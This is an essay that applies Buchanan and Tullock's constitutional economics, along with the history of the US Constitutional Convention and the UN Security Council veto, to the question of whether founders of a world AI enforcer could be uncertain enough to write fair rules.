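# Can the founders of a world AI enforcer be made uncertain enough to write fair rules?

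## What the veil of uncertainty is and why a world enforcer raises the question

The veil of uncertainty is an idea from constitutional economics, which studies how people choose the rules they will live under. It refers to a real situation in which people know who they are but cannot predict how a rule will affect them over its life. In *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, a chapter of *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock argued that self-interested people in that situation will choose rules that favour nobody in particular. They had the constitutions of democratic states in mind. Their argument is much harder to make for a world enforcer, a proposed authority with the power to enforce a narrow set of limits, such as limits on dangerous AI, against every state and firm.

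To hold the United States and China to a limit, such an authority would need more force than either could resist, and whoever controlled it would control that force. *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026), a paper from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, argues that a "world police" has never been feasible because influence over any enforcer strong enough to be credible becomes "the highest-stakes game in town". That influence is probably easiest to gain at the founding. A government that gets an exemption or a veto into the founding charter has to succeed only once, instead of winning over the enforcer's officials again and again while rivals watch. Its rivals may then need its consent to take the privilege away.

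Economists call this rent-seeking, which means spending effort to win privileges from an authority instead of producing anything of value. An AI lab is rent-seeking if it lobbies for a legal limit set just above its own models and just below its rival's next one. Rent-seeking is one way to achieve capture, in which a party steers the authority meant to restrain it.

The worry already arises in domestic regulation. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called for slower improvement in AI capabilities and proposed a plan for regulating the industry. Dave Karpf replied in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that Amodei's own company was winning the race, and asked whether the industry should police itself at all. The objection does not require bad faith, because even a sincere front-runner will find some rules more comfortable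 than others.

Buchanan and Tullock would place this dispute at the constitutional stage, when people choose the rules. *The Structure of the Models*, another chapter of the same book, describes a later operational stage, when people pursue their interests under rules already in force. A card game shows why the order matters. Before the deal, four friends can quickly agree whether aces count high or low, since none of them knows who will hold the aces. After the deal, a player with three aces will want whichever rule makes them worth more. Buchanan and Tullock used the same comparison, arguing that before play begins, each player does best by seeking rules that make a good game for the average player.

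The comparison assumes that nobody has seen any cards, but the founders of a world enforcer would have seen some of theirs. These founders are the states, and possibly AI labs, whose agreement creates the enforcer and sets its rules. Each would know which country or company it represents, roughly how much computing power it controls and how good its models are.

### Two ways of being uncertain

In *Veil of Ignorance Rules in Constitutional Law*, the legal scholar Adrian Vermeule (2001) uses the term "veil rules" for rules that restrain self-interest by making decision-makers uncertain who will gain from their decision. He distinguishes two ways to create this uncertainty. Suppose a decision will affect two people, A and B. The first method hides the chooser's identity. She knows that the decision will help A and hurt B, but she doesn't know which of them she is. The second method hides who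 will gain. She knows that she is A, but she doesn't know whether the decision will favor A or B.

Vermeule's simplest example is the blind trust. An official who regulates the stock market hands her investments to a trustee and no longer knows what she owns. She still knows who she is, but she cannot tell whether a given ruling will make her richer or poorer, so she cannot tilt it in her own favour. Vermeule observed that people who write or work under actual constitutions usually know their own identities and interests, which is why veil rules in practice mostly conceal who will gain. He also noted an intermediate case, in which some delegates to the American Constitutional Convention argued for weighing the interests of all classes and of large and small states impartially, because their descendants would be scattered among them.

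The American philosopher John Rawls proposed the veil of ignorance, a thought experiment in which people choose principles of justice without knowing their own identity, attributes or place in society, and so cannot rig the principles to suit themselves. Rawls concluded that they would follow maximin, the decision rule of picking the option whose worst outcome is least bad. From this he derived his difference principle, which permits inequalities only so far as they make the position of the worst-off as good as possible. Vermeule calls the veil of ignorance a "radical" case, and a founding conference could not use it, because nobody can make the Chinese delegation forget which country it represents.

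The economist John Harsanyi published his version in the 1950s, well before Rawls's *A Theory of Justice*. He also concealed the chooser's identity, but his chooser assumes an equal chance of turning out to be anyone in society and therefore picks the rules with the highest average well-being. In an invented example, one set of rules gives three people 5, 5 and 5 units of well-being, and another gives them 12, 6 and 3. Harsanyi's chooser takes the second set because its average is 7 rather than 5, while Rawls's chooser takes the first because its worst-off person has 5 rather than 3. The units measure well-being rather than money, so they already allow for people's dislike of risk. If the units were money, a cautious person would value a gamble at less than its average payout.

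In Buchanan and Tullock's theory, the people choosing the rules know who they are, what they own and what they believe. They don't know only whether they will be on the winning or losing side of the many decisions that people will later make under those rules. This is harder to predict when a rule has durability, meaning that people expect it to bind for a long time, or generality, meaning that it applies to all parties on the same terms, without naming or singling out any. Dennis Mueller (2003), in *The constitution as a utilitarian contract*, groups all three theories together because each derives fair rules from uncertainty about future position, but adds that Buchanan and Tullock's is "at once positive and normative". They meant to explain how people do write constitutions as well as how they should. Theirs is the theory to test on a founding conference because it requires only uncertainty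 that the delegates might really have.

The founders might not be uncertain enough. The philosopher Loren Lomasky (2013), in Liberty Matters' *James Buchanan as Political Philosopher*, was sympathetic to Buchanan's project but thought that his veil would often fail to hide people's gains and losses from them. For instance, people know which generation they belong to, so they can work out what a change in the rules on public pensions would cost them. More seriously, Buchanan and Tullock themselves conceded that their analysis has little relevance to a society with sharp and lasting divisions in which one coalition already holds a clear advantage, and world politics may fit that description.

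A modest standard of fairness is enough here. Rawls and Harsanyi disagree about what an impartial person would choose, and a founding conference will not settle that. For real constitutions, Vermeule proposes the lower goal of preventing crude abuses that every plausible account of impartiality condemns, such as officials setting their own pay or legislatures punishing enemies retroactively. Similar abuses in a world enforcer would include a limit that exempts its author, or an inspectorate that one founder can call off. Rules without such provisions would be fair enough for most purposes, though even these would be hard to achieve.

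### What the enforcer would do and who would found it

Accounts of a world enforcer are still sketches, but its mandate, powers and founders are clear in outline. It would have a narrow mandate to keep everyone, including governments, within agreed limits on the most dangerous AI. Governments would still control taxes, borders and trade. The enforcer would need the power to inspect the data centres where developers train large models, to cut off chips or shut down a training run, and to overcome a state that refused to comply. In the most ambitious version, which Forethought discusses, the United States and China jointly build a military force and put AI systems in control of it.

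Those two countries are the most important founders, because limits on AI would have little effect without them. Other states would have claims too, especially those that supply essential parts of the semiconductor industry. It is less certain that the leading labs would be founders. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) considers how the first project to build AGI (artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people can) might turn into a world government without anyone planning it. If AGI quickly led to far more capable systems, the project could gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for one party to dominate all others. Forethought thinks a private company is the least likely to get that far, because its home government has far more force, can monitor it and can take it over. Labs might therefore take part in the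 founding only with their governments' permission, though they would bring technical knowledge that the governments lack.

The same note illustrates what founders would fight over. If every country had one vote, each of about a hundred small countries would have at least 100 times as much voting power per person as the United States. If every person had one vote, power would shift to whichever country's population grew fastest, and Forethought expects AGI to make very rapid population growth possible, including growth in the number of digital citizens. Forethought prefers fixed votes weighted by country, partly because the United States would find them easier to accept. All three schemes can be written in general language, but any delegate with a table of populations could tell which one suits her country, at least for the first few years.

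### Where things stand

No world enforcer exists. In September 2026, six AI companies signed a voluntary agreement with President Trump that covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). That month, world leaders at the United Nations called for restraint in the race to build superintelligence. In a *Statement* for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, Anthony Aguirre (2026) welcomed their words and asked for practical solutions.

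The closest calls for something stronger come from the AI industry. In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading labs signed "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter that asks the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing AI development. The letter does not ask any company to slow down now, according to Nolan (2026) in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. In November Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined legislation with outside testing, evaluators inside the labs and limits on how fast AI may improve itself. He rejected a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". He had earlier urged the United States to seek coordination with China on AI safety, but neither the letter nor his essay proposes a body that could compel both countries.

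Also in November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed "common limits" that developers would commit not to cross until they could better understand and monitor AI behaviour. On 2 December Philippe Fauchet (2026), in *The AI race needs global rules, not voluntary promises*, argued that such limits would fail without a global agreement, and asked whether companies, governments or an independent body would monitor compliance.

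Pachocki's proposal is also a small example of the problem with founding rules. He suggested basing the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, on which more capable models tend to score lower. In *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Davidmanheim (2026) pointed out that Anthropic's models split each word into more tokens, the fragments of text a model processes, than OpenAI's do. Smaller fragments are easier to predict, so a simple limit on perplexity per token would make Anthropic's models look closer to the limit than they are, and the proposal came from Anthropic's main rival. Nothing suggests that Pachocki intended this. He allowed for other measurements, and measuring perplexity per character would remove the distortion. Still, even when a limit names no one, an expert may be able to tell in advance whom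 it will disadvantage, and experts will draft the limits.

There are four positions on whether uncertainty could still lead the founders to write fair rules. By Buchanan and Tullock's reasoning, if the rules last long enough and apply to everyone on the same terms, each founder will be too unsure of its future position to favour itself. Sceptics answer that founders know what they represent and how strong they are, and will bargain from that strength. Forethought argues for early agreements on the grounds that the veil is temporary, and that while nobody can tell who will win the AI race, each side has reason to accept terms it would refuse once it was ahead. Others would create the uncertainty by procedure, for example by having the founders agree on the rules and then draw lots for their positions under them.

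## The case that lasting, general rules make founders impartial

Buchanan and Tullock's argument starts with one person choosing a voting rule. In *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, they suppose that a group has already decided to do something collectively, and ask how many members should have to agree before the group acts. The chooser is selfish and wants to minimize her own costs, which are of two kinds.

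External costs are the harm a member expects from decisions others make against her interests. They are very high if any one member can commit the whole group. Buchanan and Tullock imagine a town where any resident can order repairs to her own street at the taxpayers' expense. Each resident gets most of the benefit and pays a small part of the bill, so the town spends far too much on roads. External costs fall as more people have to agree, and they reach zero when everyone must, because nobody will consent to being harmed.

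Decision costs are the time and effort it takes to reach agreement. As more members must agree, these costs rise slowly at first, because if one member asks too much, the others can turn to someone else. They rise steeply near unanimity. When the group needs every member's consent, each can hold out for most of the gain, and many worthwhile bargains never happen.

The chooser picks the majority at which the two costs add up to the least. These invented numbers show the costs that one member of a ten-member council might expect:

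| Votes needed out of ten | External costs | Decision costs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 3 | 70 | 2 | 72 |
| 5 | 45 | 6 | 51 |
| 6 | 33 | 9 | 42 |
| 7 | 24 | 13 | 37 |
| 8 | 15 | 20 | 35 |
| 9 | 6 | 38 | 44 |
| 10 | 0 | 90 | 90 |

She would choose eight votes. Buchanan and Tullock saw nothing special about a simple majority, which is one point on the curve. She also compares the total with the cost of having no council. If an unregulated AI race would cost her 60, she is better off with a council that requires anything from five to nine votes, but worse off with one that requires all ten.

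Different decisions call for different majorities. When a group could take away rights that its members already hold, external costs stay high until nearly everyone has to agree, so Buchanan and Tullock expected people to insist on something close to unanimity. For a world enforcer, the decision that each founder fears most is probably an order to shut down a country's largest data centres, so each will want a veto over it. If they all get one, the enforcer cannot carry out such an order against a founder that objects.

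General rules partly solve this problem. Buchanan and Tullock argued that requiring a group to treat all its members alike lowers external costs under every voting rule, so people will accept smaller majorities. If equal treatment halved the external costs in the table, the lowest-cost rule would require seven votes instead of eight. A founder can more safely give up its veto if any limit the others impose on it must also apply to them.

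### Why everyone might agree on the rules

The argument so far covers only one person choosing a rule. Ten founders might prefer ten different rules, and to settle the matter by vote they would first need a rule for that vote. Buchanan and Tullock avoid this regress by assuming that the constitution itself needs everyone's consent. That assumption seems strange given what they wrote about people holding out, and they defend it mainly by appealing to uncertainty.

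A constitution governs a long series of decisions, most of which its writers can't foresee, so the chooser expects to win some and lose others. In *The Rule of Unanimity*, the next chapter of their book, Buchanan and Tullock describe her as a "randomly distributed" participant in these future decisions. She compares what she would gain when she wins with what she would lose when she loses, and doesn't have to weigh other people's welfare against her own. Others who are equally uncertain make much the same comparison. Selfish and altruistic people might then vote alike, and all ten founders could agree to let later decisions pass with eight votes.

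*The Reason of Rules* (Brennan and Buchanan, 1985) gives another reason to expect agreement. In an ordinary sale, either side can hold out for a better price. But if a rule must apply to everyone in the same way, a founder cannot win special terms by holding out, so it has less reason to delay.

Buchanan and Tullock also listed what a selfish person would need before she supported a rule that favoured her own group. She would have to foresee which issues would arise and how the generally efficient rule would settle some of them, dislike those outcomes, and know of another rule that gave her better ones. Buchanan and Tullock conceded that she might often meet these conditions, but they thought two others would usually stop her: her gains would have to exceed whatever she lost under the biased rule on all other issues, and everyone else would have to accept that rule.

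A lab that lobbies for a limit just above its own models knows which limit would suit it. It is less sure whether the same limit will help a competitor in five years, once that competitor has learned to train equally capable models with less computing power. The lab also needs its rivals to sign. I would rely most on their ability to refuse, but that constrains the lab only if they can refuse without serious harm to themselves.

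Uncertain founders would still disagree. According to Niclas Berggren in *The Independent Review* (2014), Buchanan and Viktor Vanberg divided any preference about rules into two parts, what a person wants and her theory of what the rules will do. Uncertainty makes it harder to connect a rule with one's own interests, so more of the argument should be about how the rules would work. For example, founders might disagree about surprise inspections because they disagree about whether surprise catches more violations, which evidence could help settle. Still, Vanberg acknowledges in *Constitutional Political Economy* (2015) that players who all want a better game are each tempted to lobby for rules that favour themselves.

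### How durability and generality add uncertainty

Brennan and Buchanan explained how the content of a rule affects how uncertain people are when they choose it. A dairy farmer will probably oppose a cut in the government's support for milk prices, because she can see what it would cost her. But she might support a rule against political interference in any prices. She would lose her subsidy but pay less for other goods whose prices the government now props up, so the net effect is harder to work out.

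Durability also makes a rule's effects harder to predict. A finance minister can easily calculate whom a one-year balanced-budget requirement will hurt. If the requirement lasts for decades, she cannot know who will be in office, what they will want to spend money on or when the next recession will come. Founders who care mainly about the next few years would feel less of this uncertainty.

The founders of an enforcer could create some of their own uncertainty by writing general rules that last a long time. Every delegate could identify the losers if a charter banned large training runs at four named sites for two years, but would find that much harder if it applied one standard of risk to every developer for fifty years.

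Brennan and Buchanan expected people in this position to avoid rules that might lead to disaster. They imagined a community that picks one member at random and lets her decide who goes to prison and for how long. Almost everyone would reject this arrangement, because the harm they might suffer under someone else far outweighs what they could gain from the power. Similarly, if ten founders had equal chances of controlling the enforcer, each would have a 90% chance of living under someone else's command, so they would have good reason to agree that nobody should command it alone.

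Brennan and Buchanan wrote that the veil may be "approached, if never fully realized". Reviewing their book in *Constitutional Democracy*, Lemieux concludes that some self-interested bargaining would remain. He also points out that the founding of the United States was far from unanimous, since loyalists to Britain had to flee.

### Why general rules leave less to lobby for

General rules should also reduce rent-seeking after the founding. In *Pressure Groups, Special Interests, and the Constitution*, Buchanan and Tullock argued that groups spend more on lobbying when they expect more profit from it. They imagined a government that provides only general benefits and pays for them with general taxes, so that lobbying brings little reward. If one industry then wins a special privilege, others see that lobbying is profitable and organise too, until every group is lobbying and paying for the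 others' privileges.

An enforcer could start the same spiral. If it could exempt individual labs from a limit, and an exemption were worth $10 billion to a lab, each lab might spend billions to get one or to stop a rival from getting one. If the enforcer could only relax the limit for everyone, a lab that lobbied alone would pay the full cost while its rivals got the same relief. But the labs could still lobby together for a looser limit, and the public would bear much of the added risk, so general rules protect the public less well than they protect the founders from each other.

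Buchanan and Tullock admitted that few collective decisions, if any, are completely general. Even a uniform cap on computing power would barely restrict a country without large data centres. They suggested that groups receiving special benefits should also bear the special costs. A state that wanted an exemption for medical research, for instance, could pay for the extra monitoring.

Buchanan later made generality a principle for writing constitutions, including in a 1998 book with the economist Roger Congleton. The principle holds that government should spread its benefits and burdens broadly. In 2005 Buchanan proposed adding it to the US Constitution, citing the economist Friedrich Hayek's suggestion that Congress should have no power to authorise "any discriminatory measures of coercion".

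Young (2023), in *The limits of generality for constitutional design*, shares Buchanan's aim but doubts that such a clause would achieve it, because somebody has to interpret the words and their meaning can change. The US Constitution lets Congress regulate "commerce" among the states. In 1824 the Supreme Court used this provision to strike down a state's monopoly over navigation, which opened the waters to competitors. By the 1940s the wording was the same, but the Court was reading "commerce" to cover almost any economic activity. Young argues that this gave Congress wide power to favour particular groups.

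Young also discusses a 2005 reply to Buchanan by Alex Kozinski, then a federal judge, who argued that all government action discriminates. Criminal law burdens people who commit certain acts, and even a uniform tax falls more heavily on some than on others. If the constitution banned discrimination, judges would have to decide which kinds were acceptable and would end up running much of the government.

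This criticism is stronger for AI, because the technical terms in a charter would quickly become outdated. A limit on the computing power used in training, for example, becomes less effective as developers learn to build the same capabilities with less. Someone would have to keep updating the limit, and each update would be a chance to favour one lab's methods over another's.

The best reply is Young's own suggestion to rely more on procedures than on broad principles. The U.S. Constitution gives each state two senators, a number that is hard to reinterpret. It originally had state legislatures choose them. Some states found informal ways to let voters decide, but interest groups that wanted direct elections everywhere still had to get the text amended. Young also cites research by Stefan Voigt and Jerg Gutmann, who found that constitutional property rights have little association with actual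 protection unless the judiciary is strongly independent. A world enforcer's charter could include procedural rules too, such as fixed terms for inspectors and a ban on inspecting their own countries.

But clear procedures also make it easier to see who gains. Small states knew they would benefit from equal votes in the US Senate. A vague principle may leave founders uncertain about its effects, but it gives later officials more room to bend it. Founders would need procedures that are both precise and hard to turn to anyone's advantage. A ban on inspecting one's own country comes close, but every charter must also allocate votes, and voting weights are easier to turn to someone's advantage.

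### The appeal to descendants in 1787

Delegates to the American Constitutional Convention made a version of this argument long before economists did. In *Thursday, May 31*, his notes on that day's debate, Madison records George Mason of Virginia arguing that the people should elect the larger house of the legislature. Mason wondered why rich families cared so little about the rights of the poor, when within a few years some of their own descendants would certainly be among the "lowest classes of society". He concluded that both selfishness and family feeling should lead the delegates to protect every class.

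Gouverneur Morris applied similar reasoning to geography five weeks later. Madison's notes, reproduced in Teaching American History's *Thursday, July 5*, record Morris's complaint that delegates seemed to be bargaining for their own states. He asked who could say whether he, let alone his children, would live in the same state the next year.

But Morris's uncertainty had limits. Later that day he proposed permanently fixing each state's number of representatives so that new states in the West could never outvote those on the Atlantic coast. He even argued that the plan served the interests of the states that would decide on it. Mason objected that new states should join on equal terms. By his own reasoning, Morris should have worried about the West too, since anyone's children might move there. Apparently he found it easier to be impartial among the existing states than between those states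 and future ones that had no delegates.

Mason and Morris could appeal to family because people moved between classes and states. An American official is much less likely to expect her grandchildren to be Chinese. The argument applies better to labs, since researchers change employers and investors can own shares in several companies. Anthropic's founders, for example, previously worked at OpenAI.

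### Whether states and labs meet the conditions

Buchanan and Tullock's reasoning depends on a long run of decisions, shifting coalitions, positions that can change and roughly similar stakes. An enforcer's routine work would probably meet these conditions better than its most important decisions would.

The enforcer would make many small rulings about which sites to inspect, whether a safety test was adequate and whether a report arrived late. If a founder had an even chance of winning each of 1,000 independent rulings, it would almost certainly lose between 45% and 55% of them. If only four rulings mattered, the founder would have a one in sixteen chance of losing them all. A single order to stop the leading AI project might matter more than everything else the enforcer did, so a founder that lost that ruling could not make up for it by winning later ones.

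Coalitions might shift more than the rivalry between the United States and China suggests. Both countries might resist limits that let others catch up, and governments of all kinds might unite against labs that wanted to keep their work secret. Countries that make chips would sometimes oppose countries that buy them.

Buchanan and Tullock were not entirely consistent about how much coalitions must shift for their argument to work. Their concession about divided societies applies only where one coalition already has a clear advantage, so the argument might still hold for a lasting rivalry between equals. But in their chapter on pressure groups, they wrote that the expectation of identifiable, permanent coalitions is enough to rule out a genuine constitutional process. If that stricter view is right, the founding could fail even if the United States and China were equally strong.

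AI labs often overtake one another, but countries change position more slowly because advantages in energy, chips and skilled workers can last for decades. Buchanan and Tullock thought that even very unequal groups could reach agreement if people could move between them. For states, the equivalent would be a real chance that today's follower overtakes today's leader.

The founders differ most clearly in their stakes. Suppose a country with many advanced data centres faces external costs three times as high as those in the table, while a country with few faces costs a third as high. If their decision costs are the same, the first will want a rule of nine votes and the second a rule of six. Buchanan and Tullock acknowledged in a footnote that sharp differences of this kind could prevent unanimity. All countries would share an interest in preventing an AI catastrophe, which gives them similar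 reasons to want an enforcer but does not make them agree on its voting rule.

The case for impartiality is strongest for inspections. Any state may one day have inspectors at its own data centres, but even a country that leads today needs to know whether others are hiding dangerous projects. With ten founders, each has nine others to watch. If the charter must be general, a founder cannot give inspectors strong powers over those nine and weak powers over itself. It has to choose powers strong enough to catch a rival but limited enough to accept at home. A government may also want outsiders to check its own labs, since it cannot be sure what those labs are doing.

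A narrow mandate also helps. Berggren argues that people could accept a constitution under a thinner veil if it set only a common framework and let each jurisdiction make its own laws, because they would have less to agree on. An enforcer limited to dangerous AI would share that advantage. But Berggren's version also lets people move to another jurisdiction if they dislike the rules, and nobody could move out of reach of a world enforcer.

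The argument is much harder to apply to control of the enforcer's forces. A founder that gained control at the start could prevent the later reversals that are supposed to make it cautious. If it expects to be able to do that, it has little reason to write rules that would protect it if it became weak.

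## The case that founders who know who they are will bargain from strength

A citizen who helps to write a constitution may be rich when she votes for it and poor ten years later, but states change more slowly. The United States will almost certainly still exist when an enforcer's charter is fifty years old, and its delegates know today how many data centres, warships and allies it has. Governments can also refuse to sign a draft treaty they dislike, whereas citizens usually have to live under a new constitution even if they object to it. Sceptics conclude that each founder will compare every draft with what it could get on its own, so the rules will favour whoever needs an agreement least.

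Buchanan himself later built a model that supports them. In *The Limits of Liberty* (1975), published thirteen years after *The Calculus of Consent*, he asked what unequal people would agree to if they began without law.

### Buchanan's contract among unequals

Buchanan imagined two people on an island, each of whom can produce food, guard it or steal the other's. Neither has any rights. Each adjusts her effort until she can do no better, given what the other is doing. Buchanan called the result the natural distribution, a term he borrowed from Winston Bush. It is wasteful, because both spend effort on guarding and stealing, and it is unequal if one of them is stronger or better placed. But each knows roughly what she will end up with without an agreement, and therefore how much an agreement must give her to be worth accepting.

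Their first agreement is a disarmament treaty. In *Continuing Contract and the Status Quo*, a chapter of the same book, Buchanan supposed that A ends up with 10 units of goods and B with 2 if there is no treaty, and that A has 15 and B has 7 if there is one. Each gains five units from the treaty, but A still has more than twice as much as B.

The model does not require an equal split of the gains. Alone, A could get 10 units and B could get 2, and the treaty raises the total from 12 to 22. Each is better off with anything above what it could get alone, and bargaining settles how they divide the rest. If they can divide the goods freely, a treaty that gives A 19 and B 3 also benefits both.

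In *Constitutional Contract*, the chapter that sets out his model, Buchanan allowed that if A could seize nearly everything B produced, the two might agree to something like slavery, with B working for A in return for slightly more than subsistence. But a poor producer can also have a strong bargaining position. If B lives better by stealing than by producing her own food, she will reject a rule that lets each keep what they produce unless A first gives her something. Similarly, a country far behind in AI but able to sabotage its rivals' data centres could demand chips, money or votes before it accepted any limits. Buchanan counted favourable voting rules among the possible concessions.

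This model incorporates much of the sceptics' case. Buchanan and Tullock had assumed that people choosing a constitution were so unsure of their future positions that they negotiated as equals in at least that respect. Buchanan dropped the assumption in 1975 because a theory that relied on equality was "highly vulnerable to positivist refutation", meaning that critics could reject it by pointing to the facts.

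Buchanan did not retract the earlier argument, however. In his foreword to Buchanan's later book, Hartmut Kliemt calls that book logically prior to *The Calculus of Consent*, which takes people's rights as settled and deals with how they should vote on shared business. The later book deals with how people come to have those rights. The founders of a world enforcer would face both questions, but they could hardly agree on voting rules for inspections before settling who may train the largest models and who commands the enforcer's forces. Buchanan's later work gives them no veil of uncertainty on those matters.

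Unequal founders could still want their unequal terms enforced impartially. Buchanan compared the enforcer to a referee whom two boys appoint for a game of marbles. One boy may start with more marbles, but neither will accept a referee who is known to favour the other. But Buchanan saw no "obvious and effective means" of restraining the enforcer after it is appointed, and he warned that a favoured group that controls it may think its own position invulnerable. A founder strong enough to enforce the terms itself also has less reason to look for a neutral enforcer.

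### Arguing and bargaining

Delegates rarely admit that they are using their strength. Elster (2000), in *Arguing and Bargaining in Two Constituent Assemblies*, distinguished between arguing and bargaining as ways for constitution-makers to reach agreement. As *Argumentative hypocrisy and constituent debates* explains the distinction, arguments have to meet a standard of validity, while the threats and promises used in bargaining have to be credible. When a delegate argues that a limit on training runs is too loose to prevent accidents, others can check her evidence, but when she says that her country will leave unless the conference raises the limit, they have to judge whether she means it.

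The threats often depend on resources outside the conference. Elster's *Forces and Mechanisms in the Constitution-Making Process* (1995) lists armies, foreign powers, crowds and the ability to hold out. At the American Constitutional Convention, Gunning Bedford of Delaware said he did not mean to intimidate anyone, but warned that if the large states dissolved the confederation, the small ones would find a foreign ally.

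The small states won equal votes in the Senate. *Small States and Constitution Making*, which compares Philadelphia with later negotiations in Brussels, attributes their success partly to credible threats not to ratify. They also stuck together, and the convention voted by state. So the largest party does not necessarily win when founders bargain from strength. Delaware was small, but the others wanted it in the union. The Netherlands could have similar influence over an AI treaty, because chipmakers depend on Dutch machines.

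Arguing can still limit what bargainers ask for. Summarizing Elster's work, Damele notes in *Argumentation, negotiation and persuasion in constitution-making processes* that self-interested delegates may have to make impartial arguments instead of appealing to their own interests. A large party that wants majority voting, for example, will say that the country needs stable government. Elster adds that such appeals would be useless if nobody ever cared about the public good.

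Whether the founders negotiate in public or in private also affects how they bargain. Elster thinks that secrecy encourages bargaining, because delegates have less need to justify their demands, but that it also lets them change their minds without embarrassment. Public debate discourages open threats but encourages grandstanding. Because they would be discussing military capabilities, governments would probably negotiate an AI enforcer mostly in private, where they could make threats more freely.

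### Too many choosers or too few

The number of people who choose the rules creates a further dilemma for the veil. Suppose 100 million people vote on a charter in a referendum. Each may be unsure how it will affect her, as Buchanan and Tullock wanted, but she also knows her vote is very unlikely to decide the result. If a bad charter would cost her $10,000 and she has a one in ten million chance of casting the deciding vote, voting for the better charter is worth a tenth of a cent to her. She might as well vote to express national pride or anger at technology companies. Economists call this expressive voting, in contrast to instrumental voting, which aims to change the outcome. A thicker veil makes the problem worse, because the less she knows about how the charter will affect her, the less self-interested reason she has to vote against her feelings.

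A small drafting group avoids this problem, since each member can affect the result and has reason to think about consequences. But its members often know which powers they will hold under the new rules, so no veil keeps them from writing rules that give themselves power.

Expressive voting is less of a danger for a world enforcer because a few governments would negotiate the charter, but the danger could return when they needed public support. Van der Merwe and Hadshar report in *Research note on the UN Charter* that after the Yalta summit of February 1945, 80% of Americans supported the San Francisco conference, which was to finish the Charter. Even by March, only 60% had heard of Dumbarton Oaks, the meeting that produced the first draft, so at least some supporters can't have weighed the draft's terms. These figures come from polls rather than votes, so they fit the theory but don't prove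 it. Still, a government could clearly win support for a charter that many people had not examined.

There is better evidence that drafters favour themselves. Elster found that the parliaments that drafted Eastern European constitutions after 1989 generally gave parliament the leading role. The new parliaments mostly had the same number of chambers as the assemblies that created them. Czech deputies required parliament's consent for any prosecution of a deputy, which protected them even from traffic penalties.

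But Elster also found exceptions. Several countries created strong constitutional courts, although no such court had helped draft their constitutions. In Czechoslovakia, Václav Havel and his advisers chose proportional representation for the first elections, although majority voting would have let their own movement win overwhelmingly. They wanted every political tendency in parliament, including the Communists. The French delegates of 1789 barred themselves from sitting in the next legislature.

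These exceptions show that drafters can act against their own interests, but states will find them hard to copy. A delegate can promise never to work for the enforcer, but her country will still be subject to it and want votes and exemptions.

### How five states got a veto

The founding of the United Nations Security Council is the closest precedent. The Council can order sanctions or military action, and any of its five permanent members can veto either. The governments that designed it knew which states they represented.

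The planners of the UN were reacting to the League of Nations, in which almost every decision required unanimity. *The San Francisco Conference and the Evitable UN Vetoes* (James, 2023) counts up to 15 vetoes in the League's Council and 58 in its Assembly. When Japan invaded Manchuria in 1931, it vetoed a resolution condemning its own conduct. They wanted fewer vetoes and an organisation that could call on armed force.

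American and British officials did most of the drafting of the UN Charter. Leo Pasvolsky led the work at the US State Department, where planning began in 1939 and became serious in 1942. Gladwyn Jebb led it at the British Foreign Office. According to van der Merwe and Hadshar, whose rough note draws on 20 hours of research, the American draft of December 1943 already had a general assembly and a small council in which the "Big Four" (the United States, Britain, the Soviet Union and China) held a veto. The four agreed on most of the other details at Dumbarton Oaks in autumn 1944, months before the smaller states met them in San Francisco.

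The leaders of all four wanted a veto in nearly all cases, as James shows, but they disagreed about whether a state should be able to use it in its own disputes. The Americans, British and Chinese initially said no, and the Soviets said yes. Each side's position suited it. The United States and Britain expected to have many friends on the Council, so they could safely abstain when their own conduct was at issue. The Soviet Union expected to have no friends there, so it would need the veto to protect itself.

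American leaders soon saw advantages in the Soviet position. In January 1945 President Roosevelt worried aloud about what would happen if the United States had a dispute with Mexico and could not vote on it. The following month, at Yalta, the three main powers agreed that a party to a dispute would abstain while the Council sought a peaceful settlement, but could still veto the use of force, even against itself.

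Van der Merwe and Hadshar think some form of veto was close to inevitable. Congress would not accept the Charter without one, and President Truman later wrote that the Senate would have rejected any such arrangement. If the United States had a veto, the Soviet Union would demand one too. Since the UN could not work without either country, each could credibly threaten to stay out. The planners also expected the UN to have substantial forces, which made control of the Security Council more important.

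The smaller states fought the veto in San Francisco from April to June 1945. Herbert Evatt of Australia suggested requiring three vetoes to block a decision, or passing blocked matters to a regional body. He accepted that the great powers might need a veto over military action, because they would do the fighting, but he objected to a veto over discussion. The smaller states also sent the great powers 23 questions, including who would decide whether a matter was procedural and so free from the veto.

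In response, the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, announced on 1 June that the Council would need unanimity even to discuss a dispute. The Americans disagreed, and Truman's envoy raised the issue with Stalin, who called it insignificant and gave way. But the great powers would not yield on the veto itself. Their joint reply to the questions, dated 8 June, extended it to any decision about whether a matter was procedural. Senator Tom Connally, an American delegate, ripped up a copy of the draft and told the other delegates they could go home and say they had defeated the veto, but they could also say they had torn up the Charter. In Elster's terms this was bargaining, and the delegates had good reason to believe the threat. In the final vote, the committee approved the veto by 30 to 2, with 15 abstentions.

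The smaller states did win a rule that no permanent member could stop the Council from discussing a dispute, partly thanks to American support. rosehadshar (2026) writes in *Lit review of some international organisations* that the other states also insisted on a supermajority. Decisions needed seven of the original eleven votes, so the five permanent members could not act without at least two others. But the smaller states failed to narrow the veto or to give anyone else a say in what it covered. Britain and France also kept the right to choose whether to put their colonies into the new trusteeship system.

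James argues that much of this could have turned out differently. The American plan of December 1943 offered two options for deciding on the use of force, a veto for each of the four powers or a three-quarters vote. France signalled before the conference that it did not want a permanent seat, but changed its mind after the Americans courted it and its diplomats saw that a veto could protect French interests. Roosevelt had considered a seat for Brazil, while Stalin preferred only two permanent members.

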